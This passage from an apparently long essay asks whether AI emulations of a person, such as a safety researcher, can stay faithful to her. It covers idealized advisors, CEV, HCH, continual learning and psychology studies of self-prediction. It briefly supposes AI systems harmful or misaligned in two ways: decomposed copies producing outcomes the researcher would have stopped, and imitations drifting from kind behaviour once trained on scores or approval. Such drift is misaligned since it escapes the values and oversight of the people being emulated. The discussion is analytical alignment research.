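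This evidence is still limited. In a 2007 review, Sackett concluded that relatively little research had directly tested how strongly the two kinds of performance are related, because few studies measured both in the same way at the same time. Klehe and Latham designed their study to meet his conditions, but it measured teamwork among students, which is very different from open research.

A simple way to get best-day work from an emulation is to run it several times and keep the best result. If the quality of her attempts is normally distributed, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above her mean. Suppose her attempts average 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten would then average about 75. She reaches that level in only about one attempt in sixteen, so an emulation that reached it every time would be a poor copy of her typical self.

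The standard also rises with the number of attempts. The best of a hundred would average 85 and the best of a thousand 92, so "her best" has no fixed meaning until someone says how many attempts she gets. Sackett avoids this by defining maximum performance as what a person can produce on demand. His example is that he can make seven out of ten basketball free throws when he concentrates. A lucky streak of ten in a row would not show that his maximum was ten. By his definition, the researcher's best-day self is what she reliably achieves when rested and trying hard, which may be well below the best of a thousand runs.

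Someone also has to recognise the best attempt, and a new problem has no answer key. If a judge's ratings correlate at 0.5 with true quality, the top-rated of ten attempts will on average be only half as far above the person's mean as the true best, at about 68 instead of 75. Even the top-rated of a hundred attempts would average only about 73 with this judge, which is lower than a perfect judge would get from ten.

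The emulation could judge its own attempts, but it may overlook the same flaws it missed when writing them. Asking the researcher herself would be better. She might not choose the best attempt either, but she would at least choose the one she would endorse. This again involves her reflective self, because people often reject what they wrote when they reread it.

### What a fully informed researcher would advise

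Philosophers have mostly used the reflective self to explain what is good for a person. Someone may want to drink from a glass because they think it holds water when it holds bleach, so what people want can't determine what is good for them. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they considered their situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. Philosophers call views like this ideal-advisor theories. Michael Smith later gave a similar account of what people have reason to do.

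A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, explains why these theories appeal to what a fully informed person would advise rather than what that person would do. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person would already know and have no reason to look. Likewise, a fully informed version of the researcher would know whether the safety test works on a thousand copies, so she would neither look for a proof nor run an experiment. An emulation that copied her behaviour would do no research. The emulation would instead have to report what she would advise her actual, uninformed self to do.

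Full information may not even be possible. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), concludes that the approach is unworkable. He argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. A researcher who had spent thirty years among theorists could not know what starting out in an experimental laboratory would have been like. Even if she tried each career in turn, forgot it before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, Sobel doubts that she could judge each one fairly from her viewpoint by then, and suspects that the process might drive her mad. He also points out that a person's idealized selves would change over time and could give conflicting advice.

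Connie Rosati doubted that one person could take in all these perspectives and still have a single coherent viewpoint. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, she also argued that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. A version of a researcher who knew what every possible career was like might care about things that mean nothing to the actual researcher, who would then have little reason to take that version's advice.

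These objections are strongest against theories that define what is good for someone. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, gwern replies that Sobel requires the idealized judge never to make a mistake, a standard no way of making moral decisions could meet. crazy88 and a co-author suggest simulating many versions of a person, who develop differently from different starting points, and letting them vote and bargain. For the researcher, some versions might have studied theory first and others experiments. A parliament like this would avoid Sobel's problem with memory, but it might split 60 to 40 on the thousand copies. Her reflective self would then have a range of answers, as her typical self does.

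Broström also favours some idealization. In his doctoral thesis, *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (2007), he and Johansson argue that surrogates should imagine a patient who knows the relevant facts, has thought carefully and isn't unduly influenced by others. They conclude that comparing surrogates' predictions with what patients say they would want can't show that the surrogates are inaccurate, since patients may answer without much information or thought.

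Park and colleagues' survey test and others like it score an emulation against the answers people actually give, so an emulation of the reflective self could lose marks for correcting a person's mistakes. This is a fair objection, but builders can use it to excuse any failure by saying that the person would have agreed with the emulation after more thought. Anyone who relies on this defence should have to predict which answers will change on reflection, then give the person time and information and see whether those answers change.

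### Coherent extrapolated volition and HCH

AI researchers have tried to turn the reflective self into something a machine could calculate. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning roughly what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but crazy88 and a co-author think it might require extrapolating individuals first.

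Each of Yudkowsky's conditions would change the researcher in a different way. If she knew more, she might see that an experiment is the better choice. If she thought faster, she might finish the proof. If she were more the person she wished she were, experiments might no longer bore her. If she had grown up further together with other people, she might have learned different methods from the start. The conditions don't determine which should take priority when they lead to different research plans.

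Paul Christiano's version is more precise. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, he imagines a person who can ask a machine questions. The machine answers exactly as that person would if they had access to the same machine, and so on without end. He calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and describes it as his best precise model of a person's enlightened judgment, though a pretty problematic one.

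An engineer would have to stop the chain somewhere. Suppose one copy of the researcher works on the thousand copies for an hour and asks ten other copies of her one question each. Each of those also works for an hour and asks ten more, until there are four levels below the first copy. The 11,111 copies would do about five and a half years of full-time work, although none of them would think for more than an hour.

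HCH gives the same result as five years of her own thought only if the problem splits into pieces that a copy can handle in an hour. One copy could check whether two models can mislead each other, and another could estimate what an experiment would cost. But if the solution depends on an idea she would have only after thinking about the whole problem for a month, no copy would find it. The copies would also share her blind spots, so a mistake she tends to make when hurried could appear throughout the tree. HCH and the researcher after long reflection are therefore separate targets, and an emulation could match one without matching the other. In practice, a prediction algorithm would also have to replace the perfect machine, and Christiano notes that the resulting system can't be more capable than the algorithm.

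### Choosing how to idealize

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that any way of idealizing a person has special authority. Even giving people full information may not be neutral, because the result may depend on the order in which they learn things. His example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist deciding whether idealization should include reading the novel can't settle the matter by asking which choice leads to the right values, because on idealizing views the right values are whatever idealization produces.

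If people choose how they are idealized, their wishes may conflict, and someone might choose a procedure that locks in false beliefs. Requiring their idealized selves to approve the procedure instead is circular and much too easy to satisfy, because a person brainwashed into new values may well approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something his present self can't understand. He can't tell whether this being has discovered what he really values or has become an alien. The researcher would face the same problem with an emulation of herself that had reflected for a thousand simulated years. If it told her to abandon the usual definition of safety for reasons she couldn't follow, she would have no way to check whether it was still faithful to her.

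He concludes that people have to create their values partly by choosing, and that they can treat their idealized selves as advisers they don't have to obey. This seems right for emulations too. The researcher can take a reflective emulation's advice seriously and still reject it, and that doesn't show that the emulation wrongly predicted what she would think on reflection.

### Whether enough idealization removes the individual

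A reader's comment under *Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who asks why someone who thinks our responses determine what is valuable should idealize those responses. Charging a watch's battery makes sense only because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Enoch's question is a problem for some theories of value, but not for most research. Whether a safety test works on a thousand copies doesn't depend on what the researcher thinks, so there is good reason to give her emulation more information. But more information would also bring everyone else's emulation closer to the same answer.

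Suppose the researcher is 80% confident that the test works and a colleague is only 20% confident. They then see six independent experimental results, and both judge each result to be three times as likely if the test works as if it doesn't. Together, the results multiply each person's odds by 3⁶, or 729, which makes both more than 99% confident. Their emulations would now give the same answer. If the two disagreed about what the experiments showed, they might need much more evidence, or might never agree.

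Some differences would remain even if the emulations shared a lot of evidence. If both think there is a 2% chance that the test will miss a dangerous failure, one might approve the test and the other refuse because the person it emulates never accepts a risk above 1%. With full information even this difference would disappear, because both would know whether the test would miss a failure. Her preference for proofs, her standard of evidence and her sense of which problems are worth trying make up most of what distinguishes her from other researchers. They are all ways of coping with not knowing the answer, so an emulation with full information would have no use for them.

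The researcher's values might survive complete idealization, since two fully informed people could still disagree about how long a delay is worth accepting to prevent a given harm. Smith thinks fully rational people would agree about what to want, but Sobel has argued against this. Carlsmith sides with those who think facts alone can't settle such conflicts, and he suspects that even one person's idealized selves might want different things. If Smith is right, complete idealization would turn every emulation into the same adviser, who would not be recognisably her. If Carlsmith is right, it could produce many versions of her that disagree, and the builders would have to pick among them.

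*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* describes how to keep a person's values without reconstructing how they would think. Its example is Phil, a retired philosopher who lived for his family and intellectual life but became anxious in old age and avoided decisions. After a stroke leaves him permanently unconscious, his daughter asks what she would decide if she shared his values, so she doesn't have to choose between the earlier and the later Phil. An AI model could similarly reason in its own way while giving weight to what the researcher cares about. That may well produce good research, but it would be the model's research on her behalf, since her way of working would play no part in it.

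Modest reflection preserves more of the researcher. The builders could give the emulation a month, a good library and enough rest, but no abilities that she lacks. It would still have to choose between a proof and an experiment without knowing the answer, so her habits and judgement would still matter. Carlsmith similarly puts more trust in an imagined version of himself that can travel anywhere and has unlimited patience but isn't much smarter than he is. No length of reflection is the correct one, and the emulation might choose a proof after a month but an experiment after a year. But the researcher can say in advance how much reflection she would accept as her own.

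Christiano has since moved further from imagined selves. When discussing what an AI should aim for, he wrote that he would like to avoid defining people's values by any counterfactual, including what they would have concluded if they had stayed safe. The AI would instead protect people while they think things through in the real world, then act on what they actually conclude. Every so often, people would look at who they had become and estimate how much of value had been lost in the change. The AI's score would be the product of the fractions remaining at each step, so small losses would compound. A loss of 0.1% a day would leave less than 3% after ten years.

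Emulation builders could borrow this idea while the original is alive. They could let the emulation reflect for a simulated week, show the researcher what it now thinks and ask whether she still accepts it as speaking for her. If she does, they could let it continue for another week. Her approval wouldn't prove she would have reached the same view by herself, because the emulation may have persuaded her. But it would be her actual judgement, and she could withdraw it.

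## Problems the person could solve only by learning and changing

An emulation that reflects for a simulated week stays fairly similar to the researcher. Some problems would take her years, and she would learn new subjects and drop old opinions along the way. The thousand-copies problem might require epidemiology, which she has never studied. A faithful emulation would then have to start out like her and also learn the way she does.

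### Copying how someone learns

Call everything that determines how the researcher would respond today her state. It includes what she knows, what she believes, what she is good at and what she enjoys. Her learning rule *L* takes that state and an experience and returns her next state:

*next state = L(current state, experience)*

Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation has the same form, though they were thinking of moments rather than months. Comparing an emulation's answers with the person's current answers tests the state but barely tests *L*.

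Suppose two emulations both begin a project with a proof 60% of the time, as the researcher does, so no test on the first day could tell them apart. After each project, one moves 5% of the way towards always choosing the method that would have worked, and the other moves 30% of the way. Both then work on the same twelve projects, one a month, in which a proof always fails and an experiment would succeed. After one month, they begin with a proof 57% and 42% of the time. After twelve, the slow learner still does so 32% of the time (0.6 × 0.95¹²) and the fast learner less than 1% of the time (0.6 × 0.7¹²).

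In real research the gap could also grow because people partly choose their experiences. If the fast learner gives up proofs in March, it may never find out that a proof would have worked in June.

To test the learning rule, an evaluator could build an emulation from the researcher's record up to 2021, give it what she read and tried over the next two years, in order, and compare the result with her papers from 2023. Gu and colleagues held back researchers' newest papers but did not give the models the reading and failed attempts that came in between. The test also needs a base model trained only on text from before 2021, because otherwise the emulation may already know the later papers.

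### What has to be settled first

"What would she think after a year on this?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the year. At a minimum they have to settle:

- What she reads, and in what order. A textbook on epidemics in January could change how she understands everything she reads afterwards.
- Who she talks to. If the colleagues are emulations too, their infidelities will feed into hers.
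- Which tools she has, such as a computing cluster, a proof checker or an AI assistant.
- How her time is arranged. Twelve free months are not the same as two years of Friday afternoons.
- What feedback she gets when she tests an idea.

Feedback is the hardest thing to supply. If the emulated researcher designs an experiment that nobody has run, someone has to run it in the real world or use the model's prediction of the result. With only predictions to learn from, she would spend the year learning the model's existing assumptions about AI systems, and she could become confident in them without any real results to correct her.

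### Copies that live for one day

One way to avoid copying a year of learning is to use many short-lived copies. Paul Christiano's scheme, which approximates the tree of consultations described earlier, imitates people working for about a day each, because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged this scheme by supposing that each copy is clever but starts out knowing only arithmetic, and could understand algebra by the end of its day. He asked how any number of such copies would invent Hessian-free optimization.

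Hessian-free optimization is a method of training neural networks that uses information about how a curve bends in many dimensions. Yudkowsky chose it because it has no simple human metaphor. A copy can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he thought nobody could use Hessian-free optimization in a design without really understanding calculus. He suspected that the copies could succeed only by carrying out the steps of a larger program without understanding them, like a dog trained to operate a computer.

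If that happened, the copies' good intentions might not help. Someone who can't follow the idea can't tell whether the whole system is using it to do good or harm. Every copy could faithfully imitate a decent researcher for its one day, and the system they form could still do something she would have stopped.

Christiano conceded that his method can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. But he expected that even people who each have little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. On intentions, he replied that systems go wrong because of particular optimization pressures, and that he hoped to add ability without adding those pressures. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided into parts, and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks where his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differ.

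Yudkowsky conceded that the difficulty would shrink if the copies lived long lives. The suggestion under John Wentworth's post, to restart the researcher each day with her written notes, is meant to give short-lived copies some of the same benefit. The start date could move forward with the real calendar, so nobody has to predict a text dated 2050. Anything the researcher learns would then carry over to the next day only through her notes.

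This could limit how much she learns. As a rough example, suppose each copy runs for a day and can absorb notes ten times as fast as earlier copies learned what is in them. Once the notes contain ten days of learning, a new copy needs its whole day to absorb them and has no time to add anything, however many restarts follow. If copies ran for a month, the limit would be ten months of learning.

Ten may be far too low. Students learn in a year calculus that took mathematicians generations to work out, and at a thousand to one, a single day could cover nearly three years of learning. A copy may also need only some of the notes, as Christiano is counting on. But half-formed ideas rarely have a good textbook, and the researcher's notes on one might be useless to someone who hasn't done the month of work behind them.

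### Whether imitation can reproduce learning

Language models also rely on notes, because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while people use them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero tattoos clues on his body because he can't form new memories.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) separates choosing the next action from the update rules that permanently change the learner, and argues that notes can't replace those changes. He thinks language models are good at imitating a typical person, Joe, as he is today. He thinks they can also imitate Joe after a month of introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics covered in their training data. But he thinks they can't imitate the process by which Joe changes over the month, at least not well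 enough to imitate him through years of building a field that nobody has written about.

Byrnes's argument starts from a program that learns to play an Atari game over a million rounds by changing its own weights. A second model learns to predict the program's moves by observing them, and its weights are then frozen. To keep imitating the program, the second model would have to reproduce millions of weight changes, each building on earlier ones, without changing any of its own weights. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this. For a practical system, he thinks the only way to find out what a learning algorithm does over millions of steps is to run that algorithm.

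Byrnes adds a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook to read. A student would find the early pages unintelligible, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and the later pages would make sense. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at problems that go beyond the book, because its weights stay the same as it reads. A commenter replied that the model could write explanations suited to itself, and that further training could teach it to write better ones. Byrnes answered that such explanations are only more textbook. Neither had experimental evidence, and the commenter's proposal seems a fair reason to leave the question open.

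Other commenters mentioned methods that turn a document directly into a change in a model's weights. Better methods of this kind would make emulations more capable but might not make them more faithful. An emulation that masters epidemiology in an afternoon and never forgets it has not learned it as the researcher would have. She might have skipped the statistics, misunderstood a chapter and got her best idea from the misunderstanding.

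Byrnes had made a related point to Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher whose plan relies on imitations of people being safe. If builders add a separate method for continued learning to an imitation, the result is only partly an imitation. Byrnes's example is a program that learns Pac-Man from people who were kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps improving by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind to them. Similarly, an emulation of the researcher that went on learning from users' approval could lose her habit of telling people that their problem is badly posed.

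Wyeth answered that he wants a system trained only to imitate, but for longer periods. Because people learn, that imitation would include learning. Builders could start with a family of possible learning rules and use the person's behaviour to find the one that fits. This would amount to estimating *L* and, if it worked, would avoid the Pac-Man problem.

Byrnes and Wyeth tried to make their disagreement precise with the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that improves by playing against itself. They considered whether an imitator that had seen AlphaZero progress from beginner to grandmaster level, a rating of about 2500, could continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human, with no further training. Byrnes was sure it could not. Wyeth thought a future imitator could, if it had access to a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

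Byrnes criticises several experiments that seem to show models learning how to learn, because the model may have seen the teacher's best play during training and copied it. He recommends cutting off the training data while the teacher is still improving, then checking whether the imitator keeps improving past that point. A similar test would suit emulations of a person, but evaluators would also have to check whether the emulation improved in the way the person would have.

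In *My AGI safety research*, posted on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) still describes human intelligence as depending on a large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which he considers "different from and more powerful than LLMs".

Builders can partly avoid the dispute while the original is alive. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) proposes a personal model that tries to emulate its user's values and preferences. It would update its weights on new text as the text arrives (dynamic evaluation) and ask the user questions chosen to be informative. Such an emulation can follow the researcher as she changes because it copies the results of her learning. But if she would need five more years to solve a problem, the emulation can't help with it until those years have passed.

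### A researcher who lives for a thousand years

Byrnes asked why, if Wyeth's imitations could learn as people do, one shouldn't run a million copies of Joe at a hundred times normal speed and let them solve the problem. Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate anyone faithfully for 1,000 years, and that it isn't clear what the right answer would be, because no human has lived that long. He thought running copies for shorter periods on many problems would be powerful, but expected it to be much less capable than other ways of building AI.

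A copy running at a hundred times normal speed would pass the length of an ordinary career in about six months and reach its thousandth year after ten calendar years. The question could therefore come up soon after the copy started running.

The researcher could spend ten years thinking in a quiet room, but no one lives for 1,000 years. To ask what she would think after that long, someone has to decide what happens to her body and brain, including whether she ages, whether her memories of the first century fade or fill up the space for new ones, and whether she gets bored with research after 200 years, as she might well do. None of this follows from what she is like now. Two learning rules could match her perfectly for an entire human lifetime and still lead to different people in year 400, and nothing about her would make either rule wrong.

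Even an exact copy of a person's brain would not establish whether the person would have solved such a problem, because the result would depend partly on how an engineer chose to handle ageing and memory.

### How much people expect to change

The researcher could tell the builders how she expects to change, but people may be poor judges of this. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older remembered. The psychologists called this the end-of-history illusion.

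In another of their studies, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

These comparisons have weaknesses. The people who predicted and the people who remembered were separate groups, born ten years apart, and memory may exaggerate change. For personality, Quoidbach and his colleagues compared the predicted changes with those in an American study that had measured the same people twice, about a decade apart. The measured changes were also larger than the predicted ones. They had no equivalent check for values and preferences.

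A prediction of little change can also be sensible. Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone's liking for adventure rises by one point in ten years, a 25% chance that it falls by one point and a 50% chance that it stays the same. Their best single guess is that it will stay the same, even though they should expect it to move up or down by half a point on average. Asking people for one future score therefore makes them look more certain of staying the same than they are. The ticket prices are harder to explain this way, because a buyer who saw a good chance of losing interest should have offered less.

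If an emulation of a researcher gives up proofs after three simulated years and the researcher protests that she never would, her protest is some evidence that the emulation is unfaithful, though not very strong.

Philosophers are a useful comparison because they hold considered views on problems that stay open for decades. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020. In the first survey, 931 people from their main target group answered 30 questions. In the second, 1,785 people answered a longer list that included those 30. Some people took part both times, and Bourget and Chalmers found some changes in these individuals' views as well as in the profession as a whole. An emulation that learned only from the profession's totals would miss many of the individual changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

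Answers given eleven years apart can also differ because of occasion noise, which a second test after a short interval can help to separate from real change. Suppose 25% of people give a different answer to a two-option question after eleven years, and 10% do so after two weeks, when few can have changed their view. If noise is equally likely to switch an answer in either direction, about 19% have really changed their view after eleven years (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.19 ≈ 0.25).

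### Experiences that change what someone values

Some experiences change people in ways they can't foresee even in outline. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can't know what it will be like for them, and their values may change once they have the child. Paul argues that people therefore can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be, and can decide only whether they want to discover who they would become.

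Richard Pettigrew replies that people can treat the value of an unfamiliar experience like any other unknown. They can estimate how likely they are to end up with each set of values, partly from what others report, and weigh the possibilities. This seems reasonable, although it leaves open how much weight someone should give to values they don't hold yet.

Research may contain such experiences too. Suppose the researcher approves a safety test, the test misses a failure and people get hurt. She might become far more cautious, leave the field or decide that proofs are the only evidence worth having. She can't say now which it would be, and nothing in her record covers it. Builders who follow Pettigrew could look at how other engineers and scientists changed after accidents. The emulation would then change as a typical researcher in her position would.

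An emulation working in a quiet room is unlikely to go through a failure that changes it. But by the time the researcher solves the problem, twenty years from now, a failure may have changed her. Without one, the emulation could remain very much like today's researcher and still be a poor guide to what she would have achieved.

### When a changed emulation is still hers

We can't judge whether an emulation is still faithful only by how far it has changed, because the original would have changed too. Brunet's standard, that a clone should drift only in ways the person might have, is better, and it applies to the cause of a change as well as the result. Suppose one emulation gives up proofs after reading about twenty failed proofs, while another gives them up because users rate its answers and prefer quick results. Both now respond to the thousand-copies problem in the same way. If the researcher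 learns from failures and doesn't much care about pleasing people, only the first emulation has changed as she might have.

Evaluators would therefore need a record of each emulation's experiences and of what changed after each one. They could compare short stretches of this record with how the living researcher responds to the same experiences, for example by giving her the same twenty failed proofs. They could also compare the overall pace of change. If she changed her mind about two major questions between 2016 and 2021, an emulation that changes its mind about ten in five simulated years is probably not learning as she does.

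Even with the right learning rule, a hundred copies of the researcher that each study for ten simulated years may end up with quite different views. This is not a flaw if the researcher's own views could develop in equally varied ways.

The person has only one future to compare the copies with, but builders can still find out why the copies differ. They could rerun the emulation with the same learning rule and the same experiences, then with the same rule and different reading, and then with other learning rules that fit her record equally well. Differences within the first two sets of reruns may be variation that she has too. If most of the differences appear only when the builders change the learning rule, the copies disagree because the builders don't know how she learns.

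## How well people predict their own and others' behaviour

Psychologists have often compared people's forecasts of their own conduct with what they, or people like them, then did, and the forecasts were frequently far off. The builders of an emulation could therefore be misled if they asked the researcher what she would do, even though her own answer seems the best substitute for observing her. They could also ask people who know her.

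### Forecasts of good behaviour

People typically believe that they are kinder and more generous than their peers. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling “holier than thou”*, asked whether this comes from thinking too badly of others or too well of oneself. They had students forecast their own behaviour and that of other students, then looked at what happened. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives these results:

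| | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The students' forecasts were 23 to 40 points too high for themselves but only 3 to 13 points too high for others. This suggests that they thought too well of themselves, rather than that they were especially cynical about their peers.

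These rates also limit how accurate individual students' predictions can have been. Out of every 100 students, 90 said they would vote and 61 did, so at most 68% of those who said they would vote were right. For the daffodils, the limit is 52%. Predictions of "I won't" may have been much more reliable than "I will", since students had no flattering reason to predict that they would ignore a charity.

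### Self-flattery and pressure from the situation

A forecast can be too high because people have a flattering picture of themselves, or because they don't see how strongly a situation will affect them. Emily Balcetis and Dunning ran an experiment that helps to separate these errors. A research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of students who were either alone or in a group of three. Other students predicted how likely they and their peers would be to help:

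| | Alone | In a group | Effect of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for oneself | About 90% | About 90% | None |
| Forecast for others | 72% | 50% | 22 points lower |
| Actual rate | 50% | 23% | 27 points lower |

Students' predictions of their own behaviour were 40 points too high even for a situation where they sat alone, and overlooking the effect of a group can't explain that error. The error grew to 67 points for a group situation, because students expected the group to make no difference to them. They did expect it to affect other people, and they estimated the size of that effect almost correctly. The Psychologist describes two similar tests, in which people allowed for the effect of mood on donations and of anonymity on cheating when predicting others' behaviour but not their own.

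Dunning calls this misguided exceptionalism, and it extends beyond moral behaviour. In one study, people thought a service offering savings tips and monitoring would barely affect whether they kept to a budget, but would make others 17% more likely to do so. The service actually made people about 11% more likely to keep to a budget.

This matters for choosing between the rigour and budget models of the researcher. If she says she would have looked for proofs even with a free computing cluster, she is claiming that her circumstances made no difference, and people in these studies tended to be wrong about that in their own case. Her colleagues' guesses about how cheap computing affects researchers in general might be more useful.

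People can also be badly wrong about strangers, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram told volunteers to give another man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an accomplice and received no shocks. Milgram described the experiment to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked how many of a hundred Americans would continue to the last switch, at 450 volts. Their average forecast was 1.2%, and the highest was 3%. In the experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, and nobody stopped before 300 volts, when the man pounded on the wall.

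*The Perils of Obedience* describes a version of Milgram's experiment in which the man supposedly receiving the shocks shouts to be let out. Psychiatrists expected about one person in a thousand to reach the last switch, but 25 of 40 did. When volunteers could choose the voltage themselves, 38 of 40 never went beyond 150 volts. The psychiatrists had therefore described fairly well how people behave without orders, but had failed to foresee how much difference the orders would make.

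Dunning's students predicted the effect of a group quite well, perhaps because they had often seen people leave a small job to someone else. Few of Milgram's forecasters had probably seen anyone ordered to hurt a stranger. The studies are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people predict others well in familiar situations and poorly in unfamiliar ones.

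### Emotions that forecasters did not expect

In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) had male interviewers ask 25 women three sexually harassing questions during what the women believed was a real job interview. One was whether people found the woman desirable. The researchers asked another 197 women to read the questions and write down how they would react, not how they should.

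Sixty-eight percent of the women who imagined the interview said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 28% said they would leave or confront the interviewer rudely. None of the 25 women who were interviewed did any of these things. About half simply answered, and 36% politely asked why he wanted to know, most of them only after the interview was over.

Of the women who imagined the interview, 27% expected to feel angry and 2% expected to feel afraid. Of those who went through it, 16% reported anger and 40% reported some fear. The more afraid they were, the less likely they were to challenge the interviewer, whereas anger made no clear difference. Women who were asked equally odd but non-sexual questions, such as whether people found them morbid, were less afraid, so ordinary interview nerves don't explain the fear. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the interviewees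 rated a list of moods and the others described their feelings in their own words. But a list would probably raise reports of both emotions, so it is unlikely to explain why fewer interviewees reported anger.

In a 2009 study by Kerry Kawakami and colleagues, people overestimated how much a racist slur would upset them and how likely they would be to reject the person who said it. Some participants were in the room when a white man made a racist slur about a Black man, and then chose one of the two as a partner. Others read about the incident or watched it on video, and predicted whom they would choose. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists*, 75% of those who read about it and 83% of those who saw the video predicted that they would choose the Black man. Of those who were in the room, 71% chose the white man, and they reported little distress. YFile, York University's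 news site, reports that 63% of them chose the white man.

Fear of confrontation is a less likely explanation here. National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* points out that nobody asked the participants to challenge the man who made the slur. They only had to avoid picking him.

The forecasts were no more accurate after the video than after the written description, so a more vivid account of a situation may not help the researcher predict what she would do in it. An emulation could also reproduce her mistaken forecasts. If the builders had only what the 197 women wrote about themselves, most of the women's emulations would refuse to answer the interviewer.

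In both studies, one group made the forecasts and another faced the real situation. The results therefore show how wrong the forecasts were on average, but not whether a woman who expected to refuse would at least have been more likely to object than one who expected to answer.

### Whether other people know the person better

Someone who exaggerates their own virtue could still know how they compare with others. If everyone overstated their chance of voting by 29 points, the forecasts would rank people perfectly, and we could correct each forecast by subtracting 29 points. Researchers test this by correlating forecasts with behaviour.

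In one of Dunning's voting studies, people's forecasts of their own voting had a correlation of 0.51 with whether they voted. The correlation was almost as high, at 0.48, for forecasts by strangers who had five pieces of information about a person's view of the election. People who know someone well can predict that person's behaviour better than the person can. Dunning cites a 1999 study by Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross, in which students' parents and roommates predicted how long the students' romances would last more accurately than the students did. Supervisors' and peers' ratings of surgical residents also predicted the residents' final exam results better than the residents' own ratings did.

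One reason is that people rely on different evidence when they judge themselves. Students predicting their own exam results give too much weight to the score they are aiming for, but when they predict someone else's, they look at that person's past results, which are a better guide. Similarly, the researcher might say that she would run an experiment on the thousand copies because she has resolved to stop losing months to proofs, while a colleague would remember that her last four projects all began with a proof.

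Dunning draws on work by the psychologist Simine Vazire to argue that outsiders are better at predicting a person's observable actions, while the person knows more about feelings they don't show, such as doubt and anxiety. The researcher's colleagues may therefore be better judges of whether she would abandon a dull experiment. But she may be the only one who knows that she usually doubts a proof for weeks before telling anyone, and a faithful emulation working alone would need to have those doubts too.

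The size of the correction may also differ between people. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many as they had predicted. Builders who automatically discounted every self-prediction would be unfair to people who predict their own behaviour well.

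### How often surrogates match patients' answers

Surrogates who decide for unconscious patients have the same task as the researcher's colleagues would have here. To test surrogates, researchers usually ask people whether they would want a given treatment in a given condition, and ask their surrogates to predict the answer. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed such studies in 2006 and found that surrogates were wrong about a third of the time. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* presents this as a challenge to the substituted judgment standard, and Lantos concludes in *Substituted Judgment* that the standard has insurmountable flaws.

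Knowing the patient's wishes in advance seems to help surrogates less than one would expect. According to research reviewed in *I Wish I Knew*, surrogates whom patients formally chose are not clearly more accurate than others, and earlier conversations about end-of-life care may not improve accuracy significantly. These conversations do make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. A colleague who has often discussed research with our researcher could likewise become more willing to speak for her without becoming more accurate.

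Surrogates may mispredict patients' choices partly because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences in unpredictable ways. But a patient who changes one preference may keep many others, so this figure doesn't show how surrogates' accuracy compares with patients' own consistency. The paper also describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that they are right two thirds of the time when the choice is between accepting and refusing a treatment.

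Broström and Johansson object to judging surrogates by how well they predict patients' survey answers. Even if there is a true answer about what a patient would want, the patient's reply is itself a guess about an imagined situation. They suspect that researchers have confused the patient's current preference about a hypothetical situation with the preference the patient would have under other conditions. Researchers may also have assumed that patients' past statements are the best possible evidence of what they would want. Broström and Johansson think surrogates may be better at working out what a well-informed patient would decide than at predicting what the patient says in a survey.

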